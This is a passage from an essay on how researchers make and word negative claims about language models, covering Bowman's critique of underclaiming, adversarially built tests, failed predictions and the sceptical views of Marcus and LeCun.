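Some claims that language models cannot do something rest on old results. In 2017, Jia and Liang showed that adding misleading text to a passage could fool models on a reading test, though not people. The best model they studied scored 81 on the normal test and 39 on one of the misleading versions. By 2019, a newer model had scored 89 and 69. Yet Bowman found later papers citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

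Studies of language models' weaknesses often cover outdated models, partly because careful analysis takes time. Bowman sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. A reader who reviewed the whole literature would therefore compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of common sense, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model of similar design, scored 96%.

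Other general claims come from tests built to make a model fail. In adversarial data collection, writers try out questions on a model and keep the ones it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly. It will score zero on a test made from the other 500, and similar models will probably do badly too. Bowman points out that even a careful person could score zero on such a test, because people often disagree about the right answer to questions about language. He found papers that cited results from these tests as evidence that language models ignore negation, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

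Bowman also found later papers citing Bender and Koller's argument about meaning as though it had shown that models perform poorly on particular tasks.

Bowman thinks underclaiming does practical harm. Suppose a company finds that a model works well for screening job applications. If researchers say the model doesn't understand language, the company has little reason to believe them, and may then ignore their accurate warning that the model is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems, since governments won't plan for abilities that experts deny. Both effects are plausible, but Bowman doesn't measure how companies or governments respond.

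### What the sceptics have in their favour

Bowman acknowledges that overclaiming does harm too, because it encourages people to use unreliable systems where mistakes are dangerous. One of his examples is a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. He thinks it severely overstated what the system could do. Optimistic forecasts have also failed. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* calls this definitively false and puts the actual share closer to 40%.

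Famous failed predictions are also a biased sample. People often write about a claim that a model can't do something when the next model does it, but they rarely write about a claim that stays true. Suppose sceptics make 100 negative claims and 30 turn out to be false. If 15 of the false claims and 5 of the true ones become famous, three quarters of the famous claims will be false, although 70% of all the claims were true. Alexander chose his examples from one prominent critic's lists of failures, so we can't use them to estimate how often negative claims turn out to be wrong.

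Some criticisms still hold. In 2022 Marcus called the lack of stability and trustworthiness the core problem, and developers have not eliminated it. Typos still lowered the scores of the largest models in *Brittlebench*. A new model also isn't guaranteed to keep all of an old one's abilities, as Davis and Marcus pointed out in connection with the frogs. But the problem has shrunk, since a model that loses a few points to typos is much less unreliable than GPT-2, which couldn't count cookies.

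### What sceptics claim now

Critics now argue less about whether models can do simple sums and more about what the method can eventually achieve. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter who is evidently Marcus says his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations (confident inventions) or reasoning. He says this still seems to be true. A reader replied that current models handle all his GPT-2 examples perfectly well.

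They could both be right. Developers no longer rely only on scaling. They also use reinforcement learning and give models tools, so the success of today's systems doesn't refute a claim about training data alone. For the same reason, the claim doesn't imply much about what today's systems can do.

In 2025, Marcus found half a dozen clear failures of compositionality in GPT-4o in less than an hour. He also predicted that people would have no trouble finding more in late 2027, because of "limitations inherent in LLMs". This prediction is better than the one about GPT-4 because it comes close to specifying a test of one hour and six failures, but it leaves open how complicated the scenes may be. In June 2026, Willison (2026) described a picture from one of Google's image models in which a bear played guitar, a badger played drums and a fox played trumpet, among crowds of other animals. The model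 misspelled "Forest Festival" in two different ways. One picture can't show whether the prediction is right, and a spelling mistake isn't obviously a failure of compositionality.

Yann LeCun, formerly Facebook's chief AI scientist, goes further in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The same month, in Expansión's *AGI has arrived*, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Astra's mathematics scores don't refute either claim, because a system could solve very hard problems and still lack other human abilities. A list of Astra's mistakes wouldn't prove LeCun right, because his claim is about what the method can eventually produce. Supporting it requires a reason why more training and better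 tools won't close the remaining gaps.

### Wording a negative claim

Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He asks for this only for failures, because developers deliberately preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and try to remove failures.

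To stay true, a report also needs to give the exact model and date, the background conditions, the number of attempts and the standard of success. The number of attempts is easy to leave out, but it often changes how much a result means. For example, Marcus's four failures with the characters on the stage are compatible with a success rate of up to 53% on that prompt.

The subtitle of the 2020 article, which said that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about", is a categorical claim. Marcus and Davis published enough detail for anyone to rewrite it:

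> In August 2020, we ran 157 tests on GPT-3. We used about 80 prompts and ran nearly all of them twice, once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7. We judged 71 of its continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable and 16 flawed. We wrote the prompts to be difficult and left out those that a game based on GPT-3 had handled well.

This version is less striking, but no later model can make it false. It also omits Marcus and Davis's main point, that systems of this kind don't understand the world. They could have added that as a separate prediction, such as "No model trained only to predict text will give reasonable answers to 95% of new prompts of this difficulty before 2030."

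A prediction like this also needs precise terms. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the author decided that the prediction had failed, then looked more closely and found the outcome ambiguous. The prediction about commonsense prompts would be similarly hard to judge unless Marcus and Davis also said who would write the new prompts, who would judge the answers, and how many attempts the model would get.
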